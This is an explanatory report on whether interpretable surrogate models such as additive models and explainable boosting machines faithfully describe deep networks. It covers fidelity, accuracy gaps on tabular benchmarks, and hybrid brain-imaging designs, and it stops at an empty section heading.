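# Faithfulness of interpretable surrogate models built on deep network features

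## What is a surrogate model, and what would make it faithful?

A surrogate model is a simple model that stands in for a complicated one. The complicated model is usually a deep neural network or a large collection of decision trees, with too much arithmetic behind its predictions for anyone to follow. The surrogate might be a short decision tree, a list of rules or a sum of curves. People fit it to approximate the complicated model's predictions, then read it to learn what that model does. The practice dates from around 1995, when Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik were extracting decision trees from trained networks. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, gives "proxy" and "shadow" models as other names for surrogates.

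Hospital risk scores show why people want a surrogate model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained several models, some of them neural networks, on the records of a large stroke trial to predict, among other things, whether a patient would die within six months. The inputs were 25 facts that doctors noted when the patient entered the trial, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. A doctor who gets a risk of 0.4 from a network cannot see whether it came from the patient's age, drowsiness or delay before treatment. Doctors are used to more open scores. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, mention APACHE III, an intensive-care score in which each measurement adds its own points to a total.

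By law, a US creditor who refuses a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these must be the reasons on which the model's decision rests. If the lender takes them from a surrogate, the notice is accurate only if the surrogate correctly identifies why the model refused the loan.

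### The network and the additive model

We can write the network as f(x) = h(φ(x)), where x is the raw input, such as a brain scan or a row of a patient record. The hidden layers turn x into a list of numbers φ(x) = (z₁, …, zₚ), called the deep features. The last part of the network, the head h, turns those numbers into a prediction. One of the features may rise with the size of a lesion, but ordinary training doesn't label it as lesion size.

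An additive model, or GAM (generalized additive model), has the form

g(z) = β₀ + s₁(z₁) + s₂(z₂) + … + sₚ(zₚ)

where β₀ is a constant and each s is a curve that depends on one feature only. For a yes/no outcome the sum usually gives the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a fixed formula converts that into a probability p. Statisticians have used such models since the 1980s. Their attraction, as Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, put it, is that the data determine the shape of each effect while the model stays readable: one can plot every curve and look at it.

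The z's can be columns of a table or the deep features of a network. An interpretable model built on deep features is a second-stage model, and its builder can fit it to either the true outcomes or the network's predictions. Fitting a model to another model's predictions is called distillation.

A plain GAM cannot represent drowsiness being a worse sign in an old patient than in a young one. This is an interaction, a part of the prediction that depends on features jointly and cannot be written as a sum of single-feature curves. A GA2M adds terms sᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) for some chosen pairs of features, so it can represent this case, but not an effect that needs three features at once.

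*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) released a widely used version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), in a free Python package. Each feature's curve starts flat and is built up from many small decision trees. The procedure takes the first feature, fits a small tree on that feature alone to the model's remaining error, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve. This fraction is the learning rate, and Nori and colleagues recommend 0.01 for the best results. The procedure does the same for each of the other features in turn, then repeats the cycle for thousands of rounds. Each finished curve is a step function that works as a lookup table. Because each step is so small, the order of the features hardly matters, and two features that carry the same information end up sharing the credit. With large steps, nearly all the credit would go to whichever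 came first. The software can also detect pairs of features that interact and add terms for them.

To predict, the EBM looks up one contribution per term and adds them to the constant. A term's default importance score is its average absolute contribution over the training data. InterpretML's *Group Importances*, a page of the package's documentation, computes this score for an EBM trained on data about diabetes patients. Body mass index ranks first (17.3), followed by a blood measurement labelled s5 (17.1), blood pressure (11.4) and sex (10.4). The package also has a second score, the distance between the highest and lowest points of a term's curve. By that score, blood pressure overtakes s5 and sex drops from fourth to seventh. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of score, even though the model and its curves are the same and no deep network is involved.

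InterpretML's documentation page *Explainable Boosting Machine* calls EBMs "completely interpretable". That seems fair as a description of the EBM itself, since the contributions add up exactly to its prediction. When an EBM stands in for a network, though, the contributions are exact only for the EBM's prediction, not the network's.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

A surrogate can be judged on its accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness, but people often use evidence of one to support claims about another. Accuracy is how well the surrogate predicts the outcome. Fidelity is how well it predicts the network's output on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is whether it correctly describes which features matter to the network and how they matter.

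Accuracy and fidelity use the same arithmetic with a different target. In the words of *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), a fidelity score treats the black box "as an oracle": its output takes the place of the right answer. For numerical outputs the usual score is

R² = 1 − (mean of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant. A high value can still hide sizeable gaps. For the neural networks in the stroke study, an analyst's surrogate of 42 terms, additive apart from two pair terms, reached a mean R² of 0.925. The average gap between surrogate and network was 0.30 on the log-odds scale, which is enough to multiply or divide a patient's odds by about 1.35.

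High fidelity also does not guarantee accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, its R² was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data. The small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed accounted for the network's advantage over the linear model.

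In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. They worry, for example, about a judge who sees a convincing but false account of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend. A network's "reasoning process" is hard to define, so a more testable notion helps. A network relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the prediction, at least for some inputs. (With a deep feature, the tester changes the number zⱼ and lets the head compute a new prediction.) A surrogate's ranking is then faithful to the degree that the network relies heavily on the features at the top and hardly at all on those at the bottom.

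A surrogate can do well on accuracy and fidelity and still be wrong about which inputs the network relies on. In an invented example, a network receives two yes/no facts about each stroke patient, whether the patient failed a swallowing test and whether the patient has a feeding tube. The network ignores the tube. It gives a risk of 0.8 to patients who failed the test and 0.2 to everyone else, and these are the true risks whether or not the patient has a tube. Half of the patients failed the test, and the two facts differ in one patient in a hundred.

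If we now fit an EBM to the network's output on 50 patients, the two columns will be identical in that sample about three times in five. The round-robin fit then gives each column about half of the effect, so failing the test adds 0.3 to the risk and having a tube adds another 0.3. On new patients, the surrogate is off by 0.3 when the two columns differ and correct otherwise. Its fidelity is an R² of 0.99, and its mean squared error against the outcomes is 0.1609, compared with 0.1600 for the network. Hardly anyone would object to either number. But the surrogate ranks the tube level with the swallowing test, even though flipping the tube column for every patient would not change any of the network's predictions. Even a surrogate that used only the tube would have an R² of 0.96.

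Rudin (2018) describes a real dispute of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that race mattered in that model even after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear in its inputs, and that age and criminal history are both correlated with race. A linear model that cannot fit a curve in age can use race to make up some of the difference. ProPublica's surrogate therefore could not settle whether COMPAS depends on race, however well it fitted.

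Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires an extra premise, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption. It holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They find that much of the literature relies on this assumption, but they do not claim that it is true.

Inconsistent vocabulary makes all this harder to see. Liu and Yang use "faithfulness" for their R² between surrogate and model, which this report calls fidelity, and Shanklin and colleagues note that other authors use "fidelity" and "completeness" as synonyms for faithfulness. Even people who agree on what faithfulness means may measure it in ways that conflict. Two common measures for explanations of a single prediction are sufficiency (whether the prediction stays the same when only the features named in the explanation are kept) and comprehensiveness (whether the prediction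 changes when those features are deleted). If a model raises an alarm when either of two symptoms is present, and a patient has both, an explanation that names one symptom gets a perfect score on sufficiency, because that symptom alone keeps the alarm on. It gets the worst possible score on comprehensiveness, because deleting that symptom changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third one, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They think the general requirement of faithfulness leaves such choices open, and that the choice must depend partly on how the explanation will be used. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. It seems right to treat a ranking the same way.

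### How far the agreement reaches

A fidelity score depends on the inputs used to measure it. A global surrogate's score is an average over the whole population, so it can hide regions where the surrogate matches the network poorly. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of incomes. A linear surrogate matched the network with an R² of about 0.65 in that range, but 0.29 in the lowest tenth of incomes.

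A local surrogate approximates a black-box model only in the neighbourhood of one input. The best-known method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), generates artificial inputs, gives more weight to those close to the original, and fits a linear model with few terms to the black box's outputs on them. Evaluators then compute fidelity within a neighbourhood of the original input, as *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes, and this neighbourhood is sometimes synthetic too.

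A local surrogate can still fit poorly. Hall tried LIME on boosted trees trained on simulated data, in which four features mattered and eight were noise. The local R² was 0.72 for a low prediction, 0.57 for a middling one and 0.40 for a high one. For the middling prediction, the trees gave 0.30 and the surrogate gave 0.47. For the high prediction, the feature with the largest contribution in the surrogate was noise. Hall leaves open whether LIME was at fault or the trees had picked up some of that noise, and the surrogate alone is not enough to determine which.

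Most surrogates, global or local, agree with the original only on a sample. Vidal and Ferry describe the usual method as minimising L(g, f) + λR(g), where L measures how much the surrogate g disagrees with the original model f on a finite set of points, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how heavily complexity is penalised. They contrast these surrogates with ones that come with a proof that g(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain. They call the proven ones "faithful", which is a third use of the word. For a forest of decision trees, an algorithm can find the smallest single tree that computes exactly the same function, but the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the forest grows.

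A decision tree can also copy some neural networks exactly. Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the rest of the computation is linear. A tree can therefore check the units one by one and apply a linear formula at the end of each branch. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree that gives the same output on every input, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm that builds one for networks that choose among actions. These trees can be very large because n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, and it is hard to find and store all the corresponding input regions.

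Exact agreement does settle whether a surrogate relies on features as the network does. If g equals f everywhere, changing one feature alone moves both by the same amount, however each computes its output. An additive surrogate can match a network exactly only if the network has no interactions. Rudin argues that no explanation can be completely faithful to a black box, since it would then equal the original and nobody would need the original. The exact trees complicate that argument, because a tree can equal the network and still be far too large to read. Fidelity and readability can also conflict when agreement is well short of exact. In the stroke study, surrogates written by GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, matched the models more closely than the analyst's did, with a mean R² of 0.976 against 0.959, but used a median of 128 terms against 42.

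One compromise is to require equality only on plausible inputs, such as regions that contain data. This makes the search easier, and nobody needs predictions for patients who do not exist, but it is a problem for judging what the network relies on. Testing whether the network relies on the feeding tube requires changing the tube while leaving the swallowing test alone, which produces a kind of patient that the data almost never contain.

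## How much accuracy do additive models give up?

If an additive model predicted as well as a network, a hospital or lender could use the additive model and would need no surrogate. People use surrogates because they believe the network is more accurate and do not want to give up that accuracy. Researchers have argued for about 25 years over how large the difference is, and the evidence has shifted considerably since 2025.

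### Rudin's case and the case against it

The best-known argument for using the readable model is Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper on high-stakes decisions in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. She calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. Her claim concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences. On such data, she writes, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than much simpler models once the features are well prepared. A readable model may even end up more accurate, because people who can see what it does notice errors in the data and correct them before the next round of training.

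Rudin also gives a reason to expect that an accurate simple model exists. A finite, noisy dataset usually allows many different models to fit about equally well, and a large set of such models probably contains a readable one. In her criminal justice example, an algorithm searched Florida records for a short list of rules. The list it found predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS. Similarly, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a linear classifier using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS.

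Rudin does not claim that the gap is always zero, and she admits that good interpretable models can take a lot of effort and expertise to build. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well. She puts the burden of proof on whoever introduces a black box, and says they should at least report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

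Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests (collections of decision trees that vote), had taken the opposite view in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He wrote that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information". A model that predicts poorly has missed something about the process behind the data, so its readable coefficients may mislead. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, his forest had an error rate of 12.3 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for logistic regression, and he preferred to learn which variables mattered by probing the forest. People who fit surrogates also get the best predictor first and then extract an account of it.

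In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that predictive models should be judged the way medical treatments are, by evidence that they help patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without a settled explanation. London thinks that insisting on an explanation, when doing so makes a model less accurate, could harm the people this demand is meant to protect.

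Breiman's and London's arguments apply only when the black box is more accurate. Rudin's other complaint, that explanations of black boxes are unreliable, does not depend on the accuracy gap, but her advice is much easier to follow when the gap is small.

### The asthma rule

Both camps cite a large American project from the 1990s that tested machine learning on pneumonia. The project aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

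Another team member had trained a program to learn readable rules from the same records, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real because doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made their risk low. The team assumed that the network had learned the same pattern and could not tell what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower AUC.

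Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), fitting additive models to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The asthma effect appeared as a term that anyone could inspect, as did similar effects for some other chronic conditions, and a doctor could delete or redraw any term they thought dangerous. The additive models were no less accurate than the other models tested. The GA2M reached an AUC of 0.858 and the plain GAM 0.854, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison did not include a neural network.

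The story is a problem for London's standard, since the network would have passed any test on held-out patient records. Only a trial in which the network's advice changed treatment could have revealed the error, and that trial would have put patients with asthma at risk. The additive model learned the same rule, so the story does not show that additive models avoid such errors. The additive model helped only because someone read the curve and knew how hospitals treat asthma.

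### Comparing readable models with each other

A GAM is one of several kinds of readable model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the widest comparison so far, testing nine methods for predicting a number and seven for predicting a yes/no outcome on 216 real datasets. They left out synthetic datasets because many come from exact formulas and would favour methods that match those formulas. They also kept the models small enough to read, for instance by capping decision trees at a depth of six.

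For the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, the EBM ranked alone at the top. Symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data), IGANN (an additive model built from small neural networks) and a polynomial regression came next. Linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction made up the bottom group. The order stayed mostly the same when Billa and colleagues withheld a quarter of the range of outcomes from training and tested the models on it. The EBM's lead over symbolic regression was consistent in rank, but the difference in R² was too small to be statistically significant.

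The methods were hard to rank on the 79 yes/no datasets. The EBM was slightly ahead, naive Bayes, a simple method, was clearly behind, and everything in between overlapped, including logistic regression. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which method would do better from dataset properties such as size, class balance and noise. This worked for numerical outcomes but almost never for yes/no ones.

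Pair terms seem to matter for the EBM's lead. An earlier study by IGANN's developers found that IGANN could beat the EBM, but Billa and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the earlier study having set the EBM to use no pair terms.

The EBM is therefore a sensible default for someone who has already decided to use a readable model. But the comparison includes no deep network or boosted-tree ensemble, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would give up by choosing a readable model. All the readable models could perform equally well on a dataset and still be much less accurate than a deep network.

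### The gap to the strongest models

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) does include the strong black boxes. It kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets used in earlier benchmarks, rejecting duplicates, artificial data, tiny datasets and prediction tasks with no real use. Each tunable method runs with its default settings and with 200 random alternatives. Methods usually do best with "tuning and ensembling", which takes a weighted average of the predictions from several good settings. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings for their method, so it had a fair chance.

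The main score is an Elo rating, which chess players also use. Every dataset counts as a set of matches, and the method with the lower error wins each match. If one method is rated d points above another, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition. The leaderboard changes as people submit new methods. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, printed all 99 entries as they stood in October 2026. These are some of them, with every method tuned and ensembled except the last two, which ran on default settings:

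| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |

By the formula, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71 per cent of datasets, TabPFN-3.5 should beat it on 97 per cent and Kumo-Tabular on 98 per cent. LightGBM's share falls to 66 per cent for classification alone and rises to 89 per cent for regression. The regression figure is rough because there are only 13 regression datasets, and the lower error bar on the EBM's regression rating is almost 190 points long.

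The EBM's score of 1,254 points slightly overstates the accuracy of the model that people would read, because it comes from averaging the probabilities of several EBMs. That average is no longer an exact sum of curves on the log-odds scale. With default settings the EBM scores 1,192, but that entry also averages eight models trained on different parts of the data.

The EBM adds pair terms by default, and TabArena's tuning kept the number of pairs close to the number of features. The EBM's deficit must therefore come at least partly from pairs that the selection procedure left out, interactions among three or more features, or less efficient learning of the curves. The ratings do not separate these causes.

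### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN-3.5 and Kumo-Tabular are tabular foundation models, and such models hold at least the first nineteen places in the October ranking. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a huge number of different tables. An analyst gives it the whole training table for a new problem, including the known outcomes, and the new rows. It predicts the outcomes for those rows in one pass, without changing its weights. An EBM learns only from the new dataset.

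Most of these models learn largely or entirely from invented tables. Cheng and colleagues describe how they trained theirs, TabAbax. A program picks the number of rows and columns, then draws a random network of causes and effects, in which each variable is a random function of the variables that feed into it. Some of the variables become the table's features and another becomes the outcome. The program discards tables whose outcome cannot be learned from the features. The model is then given some rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the remaining rows, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The first stage of training repeats this for 500,000 steps, with 64 tables per step.

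After training on so many tables, the model has in effect learned how features tend to combine and interact, so it can recognise a pattern from fewer rows than a method that starts from nothing. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this explanation, at least for regression. They improved the invented tables used to train an existing model without changing its architecture. The model's regression rating rose from 1,688 to 1,916, but its classification rating rose by only 12 points. TabArena also suits this kind of model, since 29 of its 51 datasets have fewer than 10,000 rows.

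These models widened the gap for other methods too. TabArena's "improvability" score measures how much lower the best method's error on a dataset is than a given method's, as a percentage averaged over datasets. Erickson and colleagues reported a score of 14.4 per cent for the tuned and ensembled EBM in 2025, and by October 2026 it had risen to 20.6 per cent. The score for LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, rose more, from 8.3 to 17.1 per cent. Most of the new gap seems to be between methods that learn each dataset from scratch and methods that do not, and only part of it between additive and non-additive models.

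Tabular foundation models are also harder to interpret than conventional networks. They take the training records as part of their input instead of fitting a formula to the hospital's data, so a patient's predicted risk depends on all the other patients in the table. Anyone who wants both their accuracy and an explanation of their predictions therefore has a stronger reason to fit a surrogate.

Their lead may be smaller in ordinary use than on TabArena, which splits each dataset at random into training and test rows. A random split does not test how well a model trained on earlier records predicts later ones, and a hospital has to predict for next year's patients. Cheng and colleagues also report results for BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets that includes splits by time and by group. Kumo-Tabular leads LightGBM by 279 points there, compared with 547 on TabArena. The comparison is loose because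 the two sets of ratings come from different groups of competing models. Nobody entered an EBM in BeyondArena.

### What an average rank hides

An Elo rating counts wins and ignores their size, so even a small difference in accuracy can count as a loss. In the 2025 results of Erickson and colleagues, the EBM predicted which of 30,000 credit-card holders would default with an AUC of 0.784. Seven of the ten other tuned and ensembled tree and neural-network methods did better, so the EBM lost seven matches on this dataset, but the best of them reached only 0.788. Given a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter, the best method would rank them correctly four more times in a thousand than the EBM.

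The same results give the EBM and LightGBM, both tuned and ensembled, the following scores on some other tasks:

| Task | Rows | Measure | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | 30,000 | AUC | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| German credit risk | 1,000 | AUC | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Diabetes | 768 | AUC | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Customers leaving a company | 5,000 | AUC | 0.924 | 0.920 |
| Airline passenger satisfaction | 129,880 | AUC | 0.986 | 0.995 |
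| Concrete strength | 1,030 | typical error | 4.37 | 4.21 |
| Diamond prices | 53,940 | typical error | 612 | 519 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 1,503 | typical error | 1.94 | 1.45 |

(The typical error is the root mean squared error, for which lower is better.)

On the two credit tasks and the diabetes task, the two methods differ by less than 0.01 in AUC, and on diabetes the EBM is ahead. Scores on German credit and diabetes vary by about 0.02 between random splits, so the differences on those two tasks are within the noise. In a dataset of 1,699 heart attack patients, the EBM was also slightly better than LightGBM at predicting which complication, if any, would follow. This is the sort of data Rudin had in mind, and on these tasks her claim holds up well against boosted trees. The claim holds more clearly for additive models with pair terms than for linear models. On credit-card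 default, logistic regression scored only 0.745, and the EBM closed about nine tenths of the gap between that score and the best method's.

The wing-section data show the opposite. They have only five inputs, including sound frequency, wing angle and air speed, and the outcome is a sound level in decibels. The EBM's typical error was a third larger than LightGBM's. TabPFNv2, the foundation model of the time, had an error of 1.07, little more than half the EBM's. The tuning allowed the EBM about five of the ten possible pairs of inputs. The data are wind-tunnel measurements with little noise, and the effect of each input depends heavily on the others, so there is more for a flexible model to find. By contrast, when people default on loans or fall ill for unrecorded reasons, even a perfect model would have a modest AUC, and all the good methods have similar scores below that level.

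Percentages can mislead in the other direction. On the airline passenger data, the EBM's AUC is only 0.009 below LightGBM's, the same difference as on German credit. But the EBM misorders 14 pairs in a thousand and LightGBM 5, so LightGBM removes about two thirds of the error. Datasets where the best methods are nearly perfect, like the airline data, push up the average improvability, so the figure of 20.6 per cent does not show that a bank using an EBM makes a fifth more mistakes than it needs to.

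These scores are from 2025, before TabPFN-3.5 and Kumo-Tabular, and the newer models may have widened the gap on credit and clinical data too. Their classification ratings suggest that they would beat the EBM on most such datasets, but the ratings don't show by how much. A lender or hospital can find that out only by fitting both kinds of model to its own data and comparing their errors, as Rudin proposed. If the difference is a few thousandths of AUC, the case for a black box with a surrogate looks weak in both medicine and credit.

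### Images, signals and text

The evidence so far comes from tables whose columns are already meaningful. Erickson and colleagues excluded tables made from images, sound or text because they could not judge whether methods for tables were still a reasonable choice for such data. At least 16 of the excluded datasets were made from images of handwritten digits or letters.

An additive model can learn little from a raw image because a single pixel carries almost no information about what the image shows. Suppose an image has two pixels, each independently black or white with equal chance, and the task is to detect an edge, which is present when the two differ. The chance of an edge is one half whether the left pixel is black or white, and the same is true of the right pixel. The best curve for each pixel is therefore flat, and the best additive model predicts one half for every image. A network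 can classify every image correctly because it can model the interaction between the pixels, which fully determines the outcome.

A pair term would solve this small puzzle. But even a small black-and-white image, 224 by 224, has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. Choosing the right pairs would still not be enough, because the same lesion can appear anywhere in a scan, and recognising it means comparing many neighbouring pixels at once.

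Signals that vary over time raise the same difficulty. For example, a model might have to tell a high pure tone from a low one in recordings that start at a random moment. Each sample is equally likely to fall near a peak or a trough whichever tone is playing, so its distribution is the same for both tones, and no sum of single-sample curves can do better than guessing. A heart trace is less regular, but a beat can also fall anywhere in the recording, so the value at the 300th sample has no fixed meaning.

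Text is a milder case because an additive model can use word counts, and a word such as "refund" carries information by itself. The model makes errors when one word changes another's meaning, as "not" does before "good". Counting short phrases as well as single words fixes some of these errors, but it multiplies the number of features and still misses a negation far from the word it negates.

In all three cases, the raw inputs are more of a problem than the additive form. Once the pitch of the tone or the size of the lesion is measured, a single curve may be enough to relate it to the outcome. Deep features can provide such measurements, which is why people build second-stage models on images.

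## How is an interpretable model built on a deep network?

The main designs differ in what the readable model takes as input, what it learns to predict, and whether people afterwards use it or the network. This last choice determines which of the two the ranking has to describe.

### Distillation from raw inputs

One design leaves the network as it is and uses it to label data. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained networks on tables in the usual way, with two hidden layers of 512 units each, and froze them. They ran every training row through the network and recorded its output, using the log-odds for yes/no outcomes. Then they fitted an additive model that takes the same columns as the network and predicts the recorded outputs, choosing the curves to minimise

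mean of (f(x) − β₀ − s₁(x₁) − … − sₚ(xₚ))²

over the training rows. The true outcomes play no part in this last step. They built the curves either from small trees, much as an EBM does, or from splines, which are smooth curves joined from short pieces, and the two versions gave almost the same results. The method needs no access to the inside of the network. Its ranking is a ranking of the raw columns.

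These are the results for the tree version on five datasets. Errors and gaps are root mean squares, and the last three gaps are on the log-odds scale.

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Network | Surrogate | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 17,000 | 12 | error 0.38 | error 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Loan risk scores | 42,506 | 22 | error 1.91 | error 2.35 | 1.74 |
| Telescope signals | 19,000 | 10 | AUC 0.941 | AUC 0.908 | 1.78 |
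| Pneumonia deaths | 14,199 | 46 | AUC 0.822 | AUC 0.822 | 0.35 |
| Credit applicants | 9,861 | 24 | AUC 0.794 | AUC 0.794 | 0.15 |

On the credit data and the pneumonia records from the asthma story, the surrogate's predictions are fairly close to the network's and just as accurate. On the bike data, the network is far more accurate than the surrogate, and the gap between their predictions is more than twice the network's own error. In these tests, the surrogate copied the network best where the network was no more accurate.

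In the bike data, rentals peak between 7 and 9 in the morning and between 5 and 7 in the evening on working days, but in the middle of the day at weekends. A single curve for time of day has to average the two patterns. Adding terms for pairs of features cut the surrogate's error against the actual rentals from 0.98 to 0.60, still well above the network's 0.38. Time of day and working day also interact with temperature, and pair terms can't represent this three-way interaction.

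Tan and colleagues compared their distilled curves with curves from other methods. A partial dependence curve shows how the network's average prediction changes when one feature is set to the same value in every row and that value is varied. On the loan data, these curves had an error of 3.85 relative to the network's predictions, against 1.74 for the distilled curves. Another method, SHAP, divides each prediction into one share per feature. On the bike data, predictions rebuilt from the individual shares had an error of 0.37, about the same as the network's. Averaging the shares into one curve per feature raised the error to 1.02.

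The distilled curves matched the network at least as well as the alternatives on all five datasets, as expected, since they are fitted to minimise this gap. That doesn't make them a better guide to how much the network relies on a column. Partial dependence changes one column while holding the others fixed, which is close to the definition of reliance, whereas a distilled curve can include some of the effect of a correlated column, as with the feeding tube.

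Tan and colleagues also tested directly whether the curves describe the network. In one test, they added 1 to the rental figure wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, retrained the network and distilled it again. The new humidity curve had a bump in that range. In another, they trained a large and a small network on data from a known additive formula. The small network learned the formula badly, and its surrogate's curves matched what the network had learned rather than the true formula. Both tests involve effects of single features, which an additive model can represent. When they added three interactions to the formula, one of them x₁x₂, the gap between surrogate and network rose from about 0.08 to 0.35, and the curve for x₂ did not change.

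Tan and colleagues also used one of the surrogate's curves to find a fault. The curve rose with the time since an applicant last opened an account, but credit experts expected it to fall. To check, they set that column to a range of values for every applicant and ran the network on each value. Its predictions rose for 70 per cent of applicants. So the curve was right about the average, but a single curve could not show that the network behaved differently for the other 30 per cent.

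### An EBM on the outputs of brain-scan networks

A brain scan has no readable features for an EBM to fit curves to. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Interpretable Machine Learning Model with Deep Learning-based Imaging Biomarkers*, therefore used networks to turn each scan into eleven numbers and fitted an EBM to those. Their data came from 855 participants in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), 335 with Alzheimer's disease and 520 controls.

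They converted each scan into a three-dimensional map of grey matter, 150 by 180 by 150 points, and trained a convolutional network to output the probability of Alzheimer's from the whole map. To find which regions most affected the output, they blanked out a cube 20 points wide, recorded how much the output changed, and repeated this across the map. They added up the changes over many participants, chose the ten most influential patches, each a cube 30 points wide, and trained a separate, smaller network on each. They then froze all eleven networks and trained an EBM to predict the diagnosis from the eleven probabilities. The EBM had a curve for each probability and two terms for pairs of probabilities.

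On a held-out tenth of the ADNI participants, the EBM on network outputs had an accuracy of 88.3 per cent and an AUC of 0.970. An EBM on the volumes of eleven brain regions scored 81.5 per cent and 0.899, and the whole-brain network alone scored 87.3 per cent and 0.944. Kang and colleagues then tested all three on 336 Dutch participants, 198 with Alzheimer's and 138 who reported that their thinking was getting worse. The AUCs were 0.887 for the EBM on network outputs, 0.853 for the EBM on volumes and 0.852 for the whole-brain network.

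The EBM's advantage over volumes is clear in both groups, but its advantage over the whole-brain network is much less certain. It was statistically significant for AUC but not for accuracy, and the ADNI test group had only about 86 people. In a separate check with ten random splits, the 95 per cent interval for the network's AUC ran from 0.870 to 1.00. The EBM also used eleven networks instead of one, and Kang and colleagues suspect that combining them produced the gain.

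They call their model interpretable because it gives the importance of each input. The inputs are unusual deep features because they are the networks' final outputs, each a full estimate of the diagnosis, rather than values from a hidden layer. The ranking orders the whole brain and ten patches by how much the EBM uses each one's estimate. It does not show what the whole-brain network relies on, because that network never receives the patch networks' outputs. A patch can also rank low simply because the whole-brain estimate, which covers the same tissue, already contains its information.

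Such two-part designs are fairly common in brain imaging. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 75 studies and classed about a dozen as using "hybrid models", in which a network produces intermediate features and a second model predicts from them. In one of these studies, a network computes the probability of Alzheimer's at each location, and a second network takes the resulting map as input. Munroe and colleagues call a hybrid model interpretable only if people can understand the intermediate features. A doctor can see from the probability map where the signs of disease are, but the second model is also a neural network, so how it uses the map is harder to follow.

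### A new head on sparse features

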